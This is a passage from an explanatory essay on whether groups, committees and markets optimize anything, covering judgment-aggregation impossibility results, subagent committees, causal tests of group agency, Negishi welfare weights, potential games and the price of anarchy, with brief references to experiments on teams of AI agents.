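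The prompts produced clearer differences in how the groups behaved. With the plain and persona prompts, three agents' guesses taken together gave almost no information about the group's later error. When agents were told to think about each other, their guesses were clearly informative, and they settled into more distinct roles. But three agents' guesses gave no more information than those of the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that the stability came from pairs of agents aligning with the same group feedback, which is a form of redundancy.

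None of this made a significant difference to how often the groups won. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. The last prompt's estimated benefit through increased synergy was small and just short of significance (p = 0.053). Riedl did not test whether a team beats a single agent, and this game would be a poor test of that, because one player who controlled the whole total could find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

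Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 also showed synergy and won about as often as GPT-4.1. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B usually kept swinging between too high and too low.

Riedl and Rosas now propose synergy as a general test for claims that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. Their main worked example for teams of AI agents is the same guessing game, so the evidence on such teams still comes largely from one task. They argue that components can produce synergy only if their roles or contexts differ, since perfectly synchronized copies repeat each other. Copies of one model could still meet this condition if, for example, each read a different document.

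*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) also applies the method within a single language model, to pairs of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Synergy was strongest in the middle layers. Disabling the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks much more than disabling redundant ones. This result is better evidence that the parts need each other than a statistical pattern alone would be.

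### Information without a goal

A decomposition can show whether contributions overlap or depend on each other, but not whether anyone was aiming at the result. If two children flip the staircase switches at random, the switches provide a full bit of synergy about the lamp, though neither child cares whether it is on. Similarly, a group in Riedl's game that swung between too high and too low forever would have a very predictable error but would never win.

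Mutual information also stays the same if the labels on the outcomes are swapped. Suppose the members of two two-person teams each choose between two options at random. One team wins exactly when its members choose different options, and the other wins exactly when its members choose the same one. Both teams have 1 bit of synergy about the result, and the decomposition doesn't distinguish winning from losing.

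If a group always reaches its goal, every part of the decomposition is zero, however hard its members work. When the family walking to the mountain hut gets there every time, whatever blocks the path, there is no uncertainty about their arrival for anyone's actions to reduce.

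## When does a group have a goal of its own?

Optimization power requires a ranking of outcomes. A group can form one by having its members vote, but the group's ranking can be inconsistent even when each member's is consistent.

### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. The judges disagree:

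| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The defendant wins if the court votes only on the verdict, but loses if it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts, and philosophers call the general version the discursive dilemma.

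*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore has majority support, so if the group decides by voting on the premises, it will give up the pay rise even though all three members oppose doing so.

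The votes can happen at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defense, and in September on whether to cut other spending. Unless the party is willing to borrow, its first two votes commit it to cutting other spending, even if a majority now opposes that. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group that keeps making decisions will eventually face this problem.

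### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. They looked for a rule that turns the members' judgments into judgments for the group. The members' judgments are complete (they accept each proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they already accept). The group's judgments have to be the same. The propositions include at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q." The rule must also meet three conditions:

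- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if members trade opinions, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule can do all this, as the example of the three judges shows. Each of three statements has the support of two judges: there was a contract, the defendant broke it, and these two claims are not both true. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters counts, and systematicity means that the same number has the same effect on every proposition. The court must therefore accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to hold that there was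 no contract, that there was no breach, and that there were both, which is also a contradiction. Adding pairs of judges with opposite opinions extends the argument to any larger odd number. With an even number, ties cause the contradiction.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a better-known theorem, about rankings. Suppose one voter ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which is a cycle and not a ranking. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule always produces a proper ranking if it accepts every combination of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, compares any two options only by how members rank those two, and has no dictator. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a second paper by List and Pettit (2004), shows that the cycle can be rewritten as a set of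 contradictory judgments about which option is better. But neither theorem follows straightforwardly from the other.

### The ways out

Real groups manage to avoid contradictions, but they have to give something up to do it.

Voting only on the premises gives up systematicity. It always settles the court's verdict, but the result depends on which questions the group treats as premises. More generally, a group can take its questions in order and let earlier answers bind later ones. Whoever sets the order of the court's questions then decides the case. The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the contract and then on the breach. If they vote on the contract and then on liability, the defendant is not liable, which implies that there was no breach.

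A supermajority rule gives up completeness. With k propositions, the group's judgments are guaranteed to be consistent if it accepts only propositions that get more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all. The group's judgments are consistent because that member's are. With the court's three propositions, each needs more than two-thirds of the votes, so all three judges must accept it. The judges don't agree unanimously on any of the propositions, so the court decides none of them. With ten propositions, each would need more than 90% of the votes.

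Letting one member decide everything gives up anonymity. The result is as consistent as that member, but the group loses whatever the others know. In a milder version, directors step in only when the members' votes conflict, and shareholders can still revolt. Giving different questions to different members is riskier. If Judge 1 rules on the contract, Judge 2 on the breach and either of them on liability, the contradiction can return. The court avoids it by deriving the verdict on liability from the other two answers instead of having a judge rule on it separately.

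The remaining option is to hope that opinions are similar enough. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, majority voting then gives the judgments of the person in the middle, which are consistent. This gives up universal domain, since the rule now works only for groups that can line up this way. Discussion may help members reach such an alignment, but it can't guarantee it.

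### Is the group an agent?

A group that puts its own consistency ahead of its members' majority opinions is doing what Pettit calls "collectivizing reason." In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that such a group can be an agent in its own right. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in counting a system as an agent if the best way to predict its behavior is to assume that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. The workers' company might well meet this standard, even though every worker rejects its decision about the pay rise. Two groups whose members hold identical opinions can also reach different conclusions because they use different rules. List and Pettit therefore conclude that members' opinions on a question can't explain the group's opinion on it.

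They don't claim that anything exists besides the members and their organization. List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes group agency as having individualistic foundations. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) also requires a group agent to adapt its actions to its goals across varied situations. The family walking to the mountain hut does this on a small scale.

Many philosophers still doubt that groups have goals of their own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, the dominant view in English-speaking philosophy and parts of Europe is that beliefs and intentions belong to individual minds, and groups don't seem to have minds. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. A group may have to believe what few of its members believe, but its beliefs can still be predicted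 from facts about the members. For example, anyone who knows a court's procedure and all its judges' opinions can work out its verdict.

In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) argues that a group's members can take back control by voting dishonestly. Suppose a three-person committee will grant an academic tenure if it finds the person good at both research and teaching. One member thinks the academic is good at both, one only at research, and one only at teaching. If the committee votes on research and teaching separately, honest votes lead to tenure, though two members oppose it. If those two care mainly about the outcome, they will vote no on both questions, and the committee will refuse tenure. A direct vote on tenure would have had the same result, so the members' priorities decided the outcome, whichever procedure the committee used.

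The committee has also officially found the candidate bad at research and bad at teaching, although most members think the opposite on each point. Moen takes this as evidence against treating groups as rational agents with mostly true beliefs. The example assumes that members know how the others will vote and are willing to misstate their own views. Judges who have to sign written reasons may be very reluctant to misstate theirs.

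A group can have optimization power without having a mind, so the dispute over whether groups have minds matters less here than in philosophy. To measure that power, we need the group's choices to follow one ranking of outcomes for long enough to compare them with it. A ranking may last for years if it comes from a fixed procedure applied to stable opinions, but it may change at the next meeting if it depends on who is voting strategically about what.

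### Committees with vetoes

A group can also avoid contradicting itself by leaving some outcomes unranked. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth describes a committee that chooses a pizza and changes its choice only if nobody objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. They will go from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both, but they won't swap one topping for the other.

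Wentworth's committee has incomplete preferences between the two toppings and keeps whichever it has. If it were indifferent, it would swap them freely in either direction. Refusing to swap protects it from a classic form of exploitation. A group that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a little to exchange z for y, then y for x, then x for z, and could go on losing money forever.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of outcomes, provided they contain no cycles. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee accepts only changes that leave nobody worse off. Wentworth applies the idea to one person's competing wants and to financial markets, which can resist exploitation without behaving like a single consumer. One commenter objected that the result depended entirely on the unanimity rule. If either member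 could remove the other's topping in protest, for example, a pepperoni pizza would end up as plain cheese. Wentworth agreed that the result depends mostly on how the members interact.

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth changed position and argued that committees with vetoes can miss out on gains that all their members want. In the new example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to replace it. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. From best to worst, John ranks the other toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They may therefore be left with mushroom, though both would prefer pepperoni and could have reached it by way of anchovy.

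John and David can do better by signing a contract in advance. John agrees to give up his veto with some probability, and David does the same. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They then sometimes get pepperoni when they would have got mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, they have a single ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

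According to the argument, some groups have an incentive to acquire a single goal, but they can't always do it. To do it, John and David have to expect the same offers and agree on one contract when several would benefit them both. They also have to plan ahead when they sign the contract but judge each later offer by itself, which Wentworth admits is odd. The original committee would gain nothing from such a contract, because pepperoni and mushroom are the only pair it doesn't rank, and it can treat them as equally good.

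### A test based on prediction

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for group agency that doesn't depend on how the members reach decisions. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model with a single agent correctly predicts what the group will do, including what it will do when circumstances change.

The test compares two causal models, which describe what affects what. The detailed model contains every member of the group, and the simple one replaces them with a single decision-maker. Researchers need a way to translate states and changes from the detailed model into the simple one. The simple model is valid if making a change in the detailed model and translating the result always gives the same prediction as translating the change first and making it in the simple model. The group is an agent with a certain goal if the simple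 model is valid and its decision-maker always does what is best for that goal.

By this standard alone, a rock counts as an agent with a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would adopt a different decision rule in some circumstances.

The main example is the actor-critic design, a common way of training AI systems with rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to get a high prediction. Neither has the goal of maximizing the reward itself. The actor would meet its goal just as well if the prediction were inflated, and the critic would fully meet its goal by correctly predicting no reward.

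Suppose one action brings a reward 30% of the time and another 60%. The critic predicts 0.3 and 0.6, so the actor chooses the 60% action. If someone swaps the odds, the predictions change and the actor switches. A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any odds in a simple version with one step and two actions. The pair therefore has a goal that neither part has. The proof assumes a perfectly accurate critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions before swapping the odds, the actor would stay with the action that was now worse, and the one-agent model would wrongly predict a switch.

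Sharing a goal, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that two agents act as one. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. If the four combinations are equally likely, two ones score 2 bits of optimization, while two zeros score only 1. If each player assumes that the other will respond to whatever they choose, both choose 1, and we can again model them as one agent.

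Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member's decision rule is fixed and the simple model keeps all the information the group acts on. For example, suppose the clerks in an office stamp every complete form and reject the rest. None of them would change the rule if stamping started to have terrible effects, so the office wouldn't either. The result doesn't cover members who learn or negotiate, so it offers only limited reassurance about the danger that motivates the paper, that several AI systems might accidentally form an agent with goals that none of them has.

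To measure agency by degrees, the researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens benefit from some pollution in their own country but suffer from the world total, and each country sets its level by a vote. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared their errors with those from always predicting the pollution level without any such change:

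| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Each country therefore has a utility function by design, so a perfect one-agent model exists. The remaining 5% of error comes from how the researchers estimated that model. The median-voting result is more informative because a one-agent model was not guaranteed to fit.

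The random-dictator rule picks one citizen in each country and follows that person's preferences. Each dictator has a clear goal, but the country has no stable goal, because its goal depends on who is picked. A permanent dictator would fit the one-agent model exactly. The test therefore measures consistency, not fairness or the number of people whose opinions count. The test is a proof of concept, and the researchers gave countries utility functions of the same mathematical form as their citizens'.

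### Scoring a group without a ranking

The formula for optimization power depends on how many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. Before they sign a contract, John and David can't determine that number for anchovy. If all five pizzas are equally likely by default, anchovy scores 1.3 bits if it ranks just below sausage, 0.3 if it ranks just above plain cheese, and 0.7 in the middle, where the contract puts it. Sausage scores 2.3 bits wherever anchovy ranks, because both of them like sausage best. A group with an incomplete ranking can therefore still have a definite score for some of its results.

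Even that is impossible when majority preferences form a cycle. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, then for each option, two of the three are at least as good (the option itself and the one that beats it). Every option therefore scores about 0.6 bits, so the score doesn't measure how well the group did.

An observer can always choose a ranking for the group, such as profit for a company, but the score then measures how well the group serves that ranking, whether or not the group was pursuing it. Adding up the members' own scores doesn't help either because, like the two tenants' scores, they come from different rankings. Suppose a country picks a new dictator at random every year. One builds a dam and the next demolishes it. Both were effective by their own rankings, but the country again has no dam.

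## Does a market optimize anything?

A market has no chair and holds no votes, so it lacks the procedures that courts and committees use to rank outcomes. Yet it can respond to a shortage as if someone had planned the response, and economists have proved that an idealized market maximizes a definite quantity. Which quantity it maximizes depends on who owns what, and a real market may not behave as if it were maximizing anything.

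### Knowledge that no one person has

The best-known argument that markets solve problems no individual could solve comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek pointed out that if one person knew all of a society's resources and wants, finding the best use for the resources would be a matter of logic, but nobody has all this knowledge. A shipper knows which steamers are about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities exist this week. Such facts go out of date quickly, and statisticians lose many of them when they lump together goods that differ in place or quality.

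In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source disappears or someone finds a new use for it. The price rises, so users economize and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes become more expensive, and their users adjust too. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, though perhaps only a handful know why it became scarce. Hayek claims only that they move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly.

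*Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, an essay from the Santa Fe Institute's press, describes a price as both a message about scarcity and a motivation to respond. A manufacturer who only read about a tin shortage might carry on as before, but having to pay double for tin would give them a reason to change.

Each participant in a market knows something that the others don't, so they can add far more to each other's efforts than copies of one searcher would. But Hayek's argument includes no ranking of outcomes for the market as a whole. He assumes that people have their own ends and that only they know how important those ends are.

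### What an ideal market maximizes

The first welfare theorem gives a more exact sense in which a market does well. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can be better off without someone else being worse off. According to the theorem, trade leads to such an outcome if several conditions hold:

- There is a market for everything people care about, and buyers know what they are buying.
- Nobody's production or consumption directly harms or benefits anyone else.
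- Everyone would always like a little more of something.
- Nobody can influence prices, which rules out monopolies and colluding sellers, including AI pricing agents.

The proof starts by supposing that some other outcome would make one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's new basket of goods must cost more than they can afford at current prices, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their present one. In total, the new baskets would cost more than everything the economy now supplies. But firms already choose the most profitable production at these prices, so no feasible output is worth that much.

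Pareto efficiency is only a partial ranking, because it doesn't compare one efficient outcome with another. One person owning everything can be efficient, and so can an equal division. In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Negishi (1960) identified something closer to a goal. He proved that a competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand at the going prices, maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to the utility they would get from an extra dollar. The proof assumes that utility doesn't rise faster as people consume more, that production has no economies of scale, and that everyone starts with some of every good.

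Suppose Maria and Leo own 12 loaves and 12 cheeses between them. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their loaves plus the logarithm of their cheeses, so an extra loaf matters less to someone who already has many. Maria starts with almost all the loaves and half the cheeses, and Leo starts with the rest. If we ignore Leo's few loaves to keep the numbers round, a loaf and a cheese trade at the same price, and Maria owns three-quarters of the total wealth. After trading, she has nine of each good and Leo has three of each.

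An extra bit of bread is now worth three times as much to Leo as to Maria. DeLong's *The Market's Social Welfare Function* (2003) uses this kind of comparison to find the weights in the sum of utilities that the market maximizes. If moving a crumb from one to the other raised the weighted sum, the market would not be maximizing it, so Maria's utility must count three times as much as Leo's. With logarithmic utility, each person's weight is their wealth, as Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes.

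If Maria gave Leo six loaves before they traded, they would be equally rich, their weights would be equal, and each would end up with six of each good. Their tastes would not have changed, but the market would maximize a different sum, and the earlier result would score lower on it.

Negishi's theorem also shows less than it may seem to. As DeLong observes, every efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. Negishi finds the right weights by looking for those at which everyone's spending matches their income, so one generally has to solve for the equilibrium to learn what it maximizes.

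In some markets, an observer could write down the target before trading begins. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe buyers who arrive with fixed sums of money and whose utilities from different goods add up. The market then maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities, each weighted by the buyer's budget. If a buyer's budget changed, the formula would change too.

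The weights have practical consequences in climate economics, where many models use Negishi's method to combine the interests of rich and poor regions. *Negishi Welfare Weights* (Stanton 2009) points out that the method holds the current distribution of income between regions in place. Without the weights, the models would recommend making incomes more equal. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang 2026) compares the method to "one dollar, one vote." Under simplifying assumptions, the method sets the carbon price at the average of the prices that the regions would choose, weighted by their wealth. Counting everyone's utility equally comes close to weighting by population instead. In Lang's simulations, counting utility equally raises the best uniform carbon price by 15%. If prices can differ between regions, it cuts cumulative emissions by 21%, with prices above $200 a ton in rich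 regions and below $10 in poor ones.

### Consistent shoppers, inconsistent totals

An observer who doesn't know the weights may be unable to infer a market's goal from its behavior the way one can infer a person's, even when every participant in the market is perfectly consistent.

Suppose two shoppers have $12 each. One always buys six packets of tea first and spends the rest on coffee. The other buys six packets of coffee first and spends the rest on tea.

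| | Tea $2, coffee $1 | Tea $1, coffee $2 |
|---|---|---|
| First shopper | 6 tea, 0 coffee | 6 tea, 3 coffee |
| Second shopper | 3 tea, 6 coffee | 0 tea, 6 coffee |
| Together | 9 tea, 6 coffee | 6 tea, 9 coffee |

Together they spend $24 each time, but at either set of prices, the basket they chose at the other prices would have cost them $21. A single shopper who acted like this would prefer each basket to the other. The pair also buys more tea when tea is more expensive.

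The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, a result in economics from the 1970s, concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. For ordinary consumers, total excess demand changes without jumps as prices change, has a total value of zero because people pay for what they buy with what they sell, and depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price leaves it unchanged. Debreu proved that any pattern with these three properties, however strange, is the total excess demand of some group of ordinary consumers, as long as no price is too close to zero.

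A market may have several equilibria, and prices may move away from an equilibrium instead of toward it. Each equilibrium has its own Negishi weights, so even a complete list of who owns what may not determine what the market will maximize.

The strange patterns remain possible even when everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income, according to a proof by Kirman and Koch that Kirman (1992) describes in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent*. Only exactly equal incomes rule them out. These results show that badly behaved markets are possible, but not that they are common.

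### A representative that nobody agrees with

Economists often avoid such problems by modeling the whole population as one imaginary consumer, the representative agent. Kirman objects that this method has no general justification and can mislead even where it fits past data. For example, a rule that makes investors put up more of their own money when they buy shares on credit affects only some investors, so economists may then need a different representative to match the population's combined behavior.

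His most striking objection is that the representative can prefer one situation when every real person prefers another. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, describes a community where everyone has the same income and the price of one good doubles. Suppose the representative would accept the higher price if total income became $100,000. Every actual consumer would need the total to be 56% higher, or $156,000. At $130,000, the representative prefers the new situation, but all the consumers prefer the old one.

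This is possible because, for small changes, the representative's verdict depends on whether people's dollar gains exceed their dollar losses. What a dollar is worth to each person can vary with prices and income. A simplified picture with two changes in a row shows how the verdicts can come apart:

| | First change | Second change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Loses $3, worth 1 unit of utility each | Gains $2, worth 2 units each | Gains 1 unit |
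| Leo | Gains $2, worth 2 units each | Loses $3, worth 1 unit each | Gains 1 unit |
| Representative | Net loss of $1 | Net loss of $1 | Worse off |

Jerison doesn't conclude that economists should give up representative agents. In his first example of such a disagreement, from 1984, less than 0.5% of total income was enough to remove it. The 56% example requires people to buy more of a good when its price rises, which is very unusual. He shows that large disagreements can't arise over realistic price changes if everyone's share of income is fixed and people buy more of every good as they get richer.

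### Hard to outguess

In finance, a market is efficient if its prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably profit from that information. This differs from Pareto efficiency, and neither is the same as steering toward an outcome, though people sometimes cite the difficulty of beating the stock market as evidence that markets are highly intelligent.

A prediction market can forecast an outcome well without making it more likely. Suppose traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a bridge opens on time. If it trades at 70 cents, they collectively put the chance at about 70%. They may be excellent forecasters, but their trades don't help build the bridge, and they can profit just as well from correctly predicting a delay. The market may score many bits when ranked by the accuracy of its forecasts, but when ranked by how soon the bridge opens, it scores no better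 than if nobody had traded, unless the builders respond to the price.

Traders in an efficient stock market can predict that the market will be hard to beat, but not whether a share will rise or fall, whereas Deep Blue's opponents can predict how the game will end. The tin market comes closer to steering outcomes because its prices also change what people do. If one source of tin fails, buyers look for another, much as the family walking to the mountain hut finds a way around a fallen tree.

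### Smoke that nobody wants

Even a market that steers well may steer toward something that all its participants dislike. Suppose 100 households share a valley, and a cheap stove saves its owner $20 a year but produces smoke that costs every household $1. Each household gains $19 by buying the cheap stove, whatever the others do. If they all buy one, each saves $20 but loses $100 to smoke, so each is $80 worse off.

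The stove market may otherwise work very well. If a stove factory burns down, the price rises and other manufacturers step in, so the smoke soon returns. An observer who ranked smokier outcomes higher would give this market a high score, and might predict its behavior well by assuming that it wanted smoke. But the market does badly by the households' own rankings. Smoke is an externality because it harms people who are not party to the sale, and the first welfare theorem assumes there are no externalities. Selfish choices can cause losses in many other settings, with or without prices.

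Giving someone legal rights over the air could bring the smoke into the market, but the result would depend on who got the rights. Neighbors have to pay stove owners to stop if the owners may pollute, but the owners have to pay if their neighbors have a right to clean air. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) finds that in climate models, a right to pollute and a right to be free of pollution correspond to different welfare weights.

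### When one goal is a good approximation

Defenders of the representative agent can reply that a description doesn't have to be exact to be useful. While ownership, laws and tastes stay roughly the same, the Negishi weights should too, and a single goal may predict small changes well. Aggregate data seem to support them. Jerison notes that national spending over time rarely contradicts itself the way the two shoppers did. But this is a weak test in a growing economy. If people couldn't have afforded this year's basket last year, their choice last year doesn't show that they preferred what they bought then.

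Differences between people can also make total demand smoother. If everyone stops buying tea at the same price, total demand drops suddenly, but if people stop at different prices, it falls gradually. Kirman describes work by Hildenbrand and Grandmont in which enough variety in incomes or tastes makes total demand well behaved. Grandmont's result doesn't require people to maximize anything, only to stay within their budgets.

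Demand that changes smoothly with price is poor evidence of a goal. *Tests of Competing Theories of Consumer Choice and the Representative Consumer Hypothesis* (1987) discusses a model by the economist Gary Becker in which people choose essentially at random. Suppose many shoppers each have $12 and spend it all on tea and coffee, with every amount of tea they can afford equally likely. On average, they buy six packets of tea when a packet is $1 and three when it is $2. A sensible shopper who always spent half the money on tea would buy the same amounts, but none of these shoppers follows that rule.

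A more demanding test is whether purchases differ more between households when every household gets the same small rise in income. If they do, it is safer to describe the market as a single consumer. Jerison reports that spending data from France, Britain and the United States are consistent with this pattern for broad categories of goods. The most direct test would be to fit one goal to a market's past behavior and check whether it still predicts demand after a tax or an inheritance law has moved wealth between people. If the goal has to be refitted after every such change, it describes the distribution of wealth at least as much as the market.

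Some evidence suggests that refitting is often necessary. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy*, simulated an economy of varied households that couldn't fully insure themselves against risk or freely adjust their working hours. They then tried to explain total employment, consumption and wages as the choices of a single household. This worked only if the household's tastes changed over time or its utility function had an implausible shape. Economists often find the same when they fit one household to American data.

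## What is lost when optimizers work against each other?

The households in the smoky valley each end up $80 a year worse off, although none of them wants to harm a neighbor. Yet they behave as if they were working together to maximize a single total, $19 times the number of cheap stoves. A household that buys a cheap stove gains $19 whatever the others do, so each purchase raises this total by exactly what the buyer gains.

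### Climbing the same hill

Game theorists call this a potential game. In such a game, a single function of everyone's choices, the potential, tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player alone changes their choice, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's own payoff. Endriss (2024), in *Congestion Games*, illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess. With his payoffs read as years in prison, the game looks like this:

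| | Sentences | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Neither confesses | 10 years each | 50 |
| One confesses | 0 years for that one, 25 for the other | 60 |
| Both confess | 20 years each | 65 |

The first prisoner to confess takes ten years off their own sentence, and the potential rises by 10. The second prisoner then takes five years off theirs by confessing too, and the potential rises by another 5. The potential is now at its highest, but both prisoners serve twice as long as they would have if both had stayed silent.

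Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that every potential game with a finite number of possible combinations of choices has an equilibrium, a combination that no player can improve on by changing only their own choice. Each move that improves a player's own result also raises the potential, which can't keep rising forever when the number of combinations is finite. Players who take turns improving their own results therefore act like a single optimizer raising the potential, even if none of them knows about it. They may stop before the potential reaches its highest value, like the two players who both chose 0 when both would have preferred 1.

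The members' bits can even add up exactly in such a game. Suppose that by default each of the 100 households picks a stove by tossing a coin. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations has a cheap stove in every house, so when outcomes are ranked by the potential, the valley scores 100 bits, one for each household. The same outcome scores zero when ranked by the households' combined finances, because it is the worst possible.

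### The price of anarchy

Traffic is a milder case, because drivers want to avoid each other as well as to arrive quickly. In the standard example, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, a wide road into town always takes an hour, and a narrow one takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would need an hour and half 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The ratio of the selfish result to the best one, here 4/3, is called the price of anarchy.

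Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, explain the loss by comparing two functions. If a share x of drivers takes the narrow road, the average travel time in hours is (1 − x) + x², which is lowest at x = 1/2. Selfish drivers' choices together minimize (1 − x) + x²/2 instead, which is lowest at x = 1. The two differ because a driver who joins the narrow road considers their own travel time but not the time they add to everyone else's. A toll equal to that added time would fix the problem. With an even split, the narrow road would take 30 minutes plus a toll worth another 30, matching the wide road's 60 minutes.

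Roughgarden and Tardos prove that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio in any road network, however complicated, if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and the delay on each road has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on that road and neither a nor b is negative. With a finite number of drivers who each add the same amount of traffic and use a single route, the bound rises to 2.5.

The proof of the 4/3 bound starts by halving the selfish traffic on every road. Half as many drivers each take at least half as long, so their total travel time is at least a quarter of the original. With delays of this form, no other arrangement carries that many drivers in less total time. Putting the other half of the drivers back adds at least half the original total, because each of them adds at least as much to everyone's combined travel time as one journey took in the original traffic. Any arrangement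 of the full traffic therefore takes at least three-quarters of the selfish total, and on Pigou's roads the best arrangement takes exactly that.

The bound no longer holds if congestion sets in suddenly. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it stays fast until it is nearly full. Selfish drivers still all take it, and each spends an hour. If about 21% of them took the wide road instead, the rest would arrive in under six minutes and the average would be 17 minutes. As delays get steeper, the ratio of selfish to coordinated travel time grows without limit. Even then, Roughgarden and Tardos show that selfish drivers never spend more time in total than twice as many perfectly coordinated drivers would.

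Adding a road can also make everyone slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Imagine two routes, each with a wide stretch that always takes an hour and a narrow stretch that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of all drivers using it. One route starts with its narrow stretch and the other ends with it. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and each trip takes an hour and a half. If the city adds an instant shortcut that joins the two narrow stretches, everyone uses both of them and the trip takes two hours. Nobody can save time by going back to a wide stretch, since that takes an hour too.

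Optimizers that work against each other can cause losses, but they don't always. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) calculates a price of anarchy of 1.33 for a version of Braess's network, but exactly 1 for a simplified Amsterdam metro, both before and after the city added new connections. A value of 1 means that selfish passengers do as well as a central planner could.

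These figures describe travelers who have settled into an equilibrium, but simultaneous decisions can keep them from reaching one. For example, if everyone hears that a road is empty and takes it, the road becomes crowded. AI agents may also respond differently from people. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that the two reacted in opposite ways to the same warning.

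Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven small language models that repeatedly had to decide whether to use a shared resource, as seven cars might compete for two charging points. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of them, a varied population that learned from experience overloaded it more often than simple agents that acted at random. When the resource could serve more of them, the varied population did better. But Johnson set the simple agents to try at a rate that matched the capacity and never told the other agents what the capacity was, so the comparison shows the value of a good rule at least as much as the dangers of intelligence.

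Johnson also reports that some agents scored well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, the most successful group won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of them. The scoring rule counted agents as winners if they stayed away from an overloaded resource. At least nine in ten of the group's wins must have been of this kind, so these agents mostly avoided a failure and did not profit from it.

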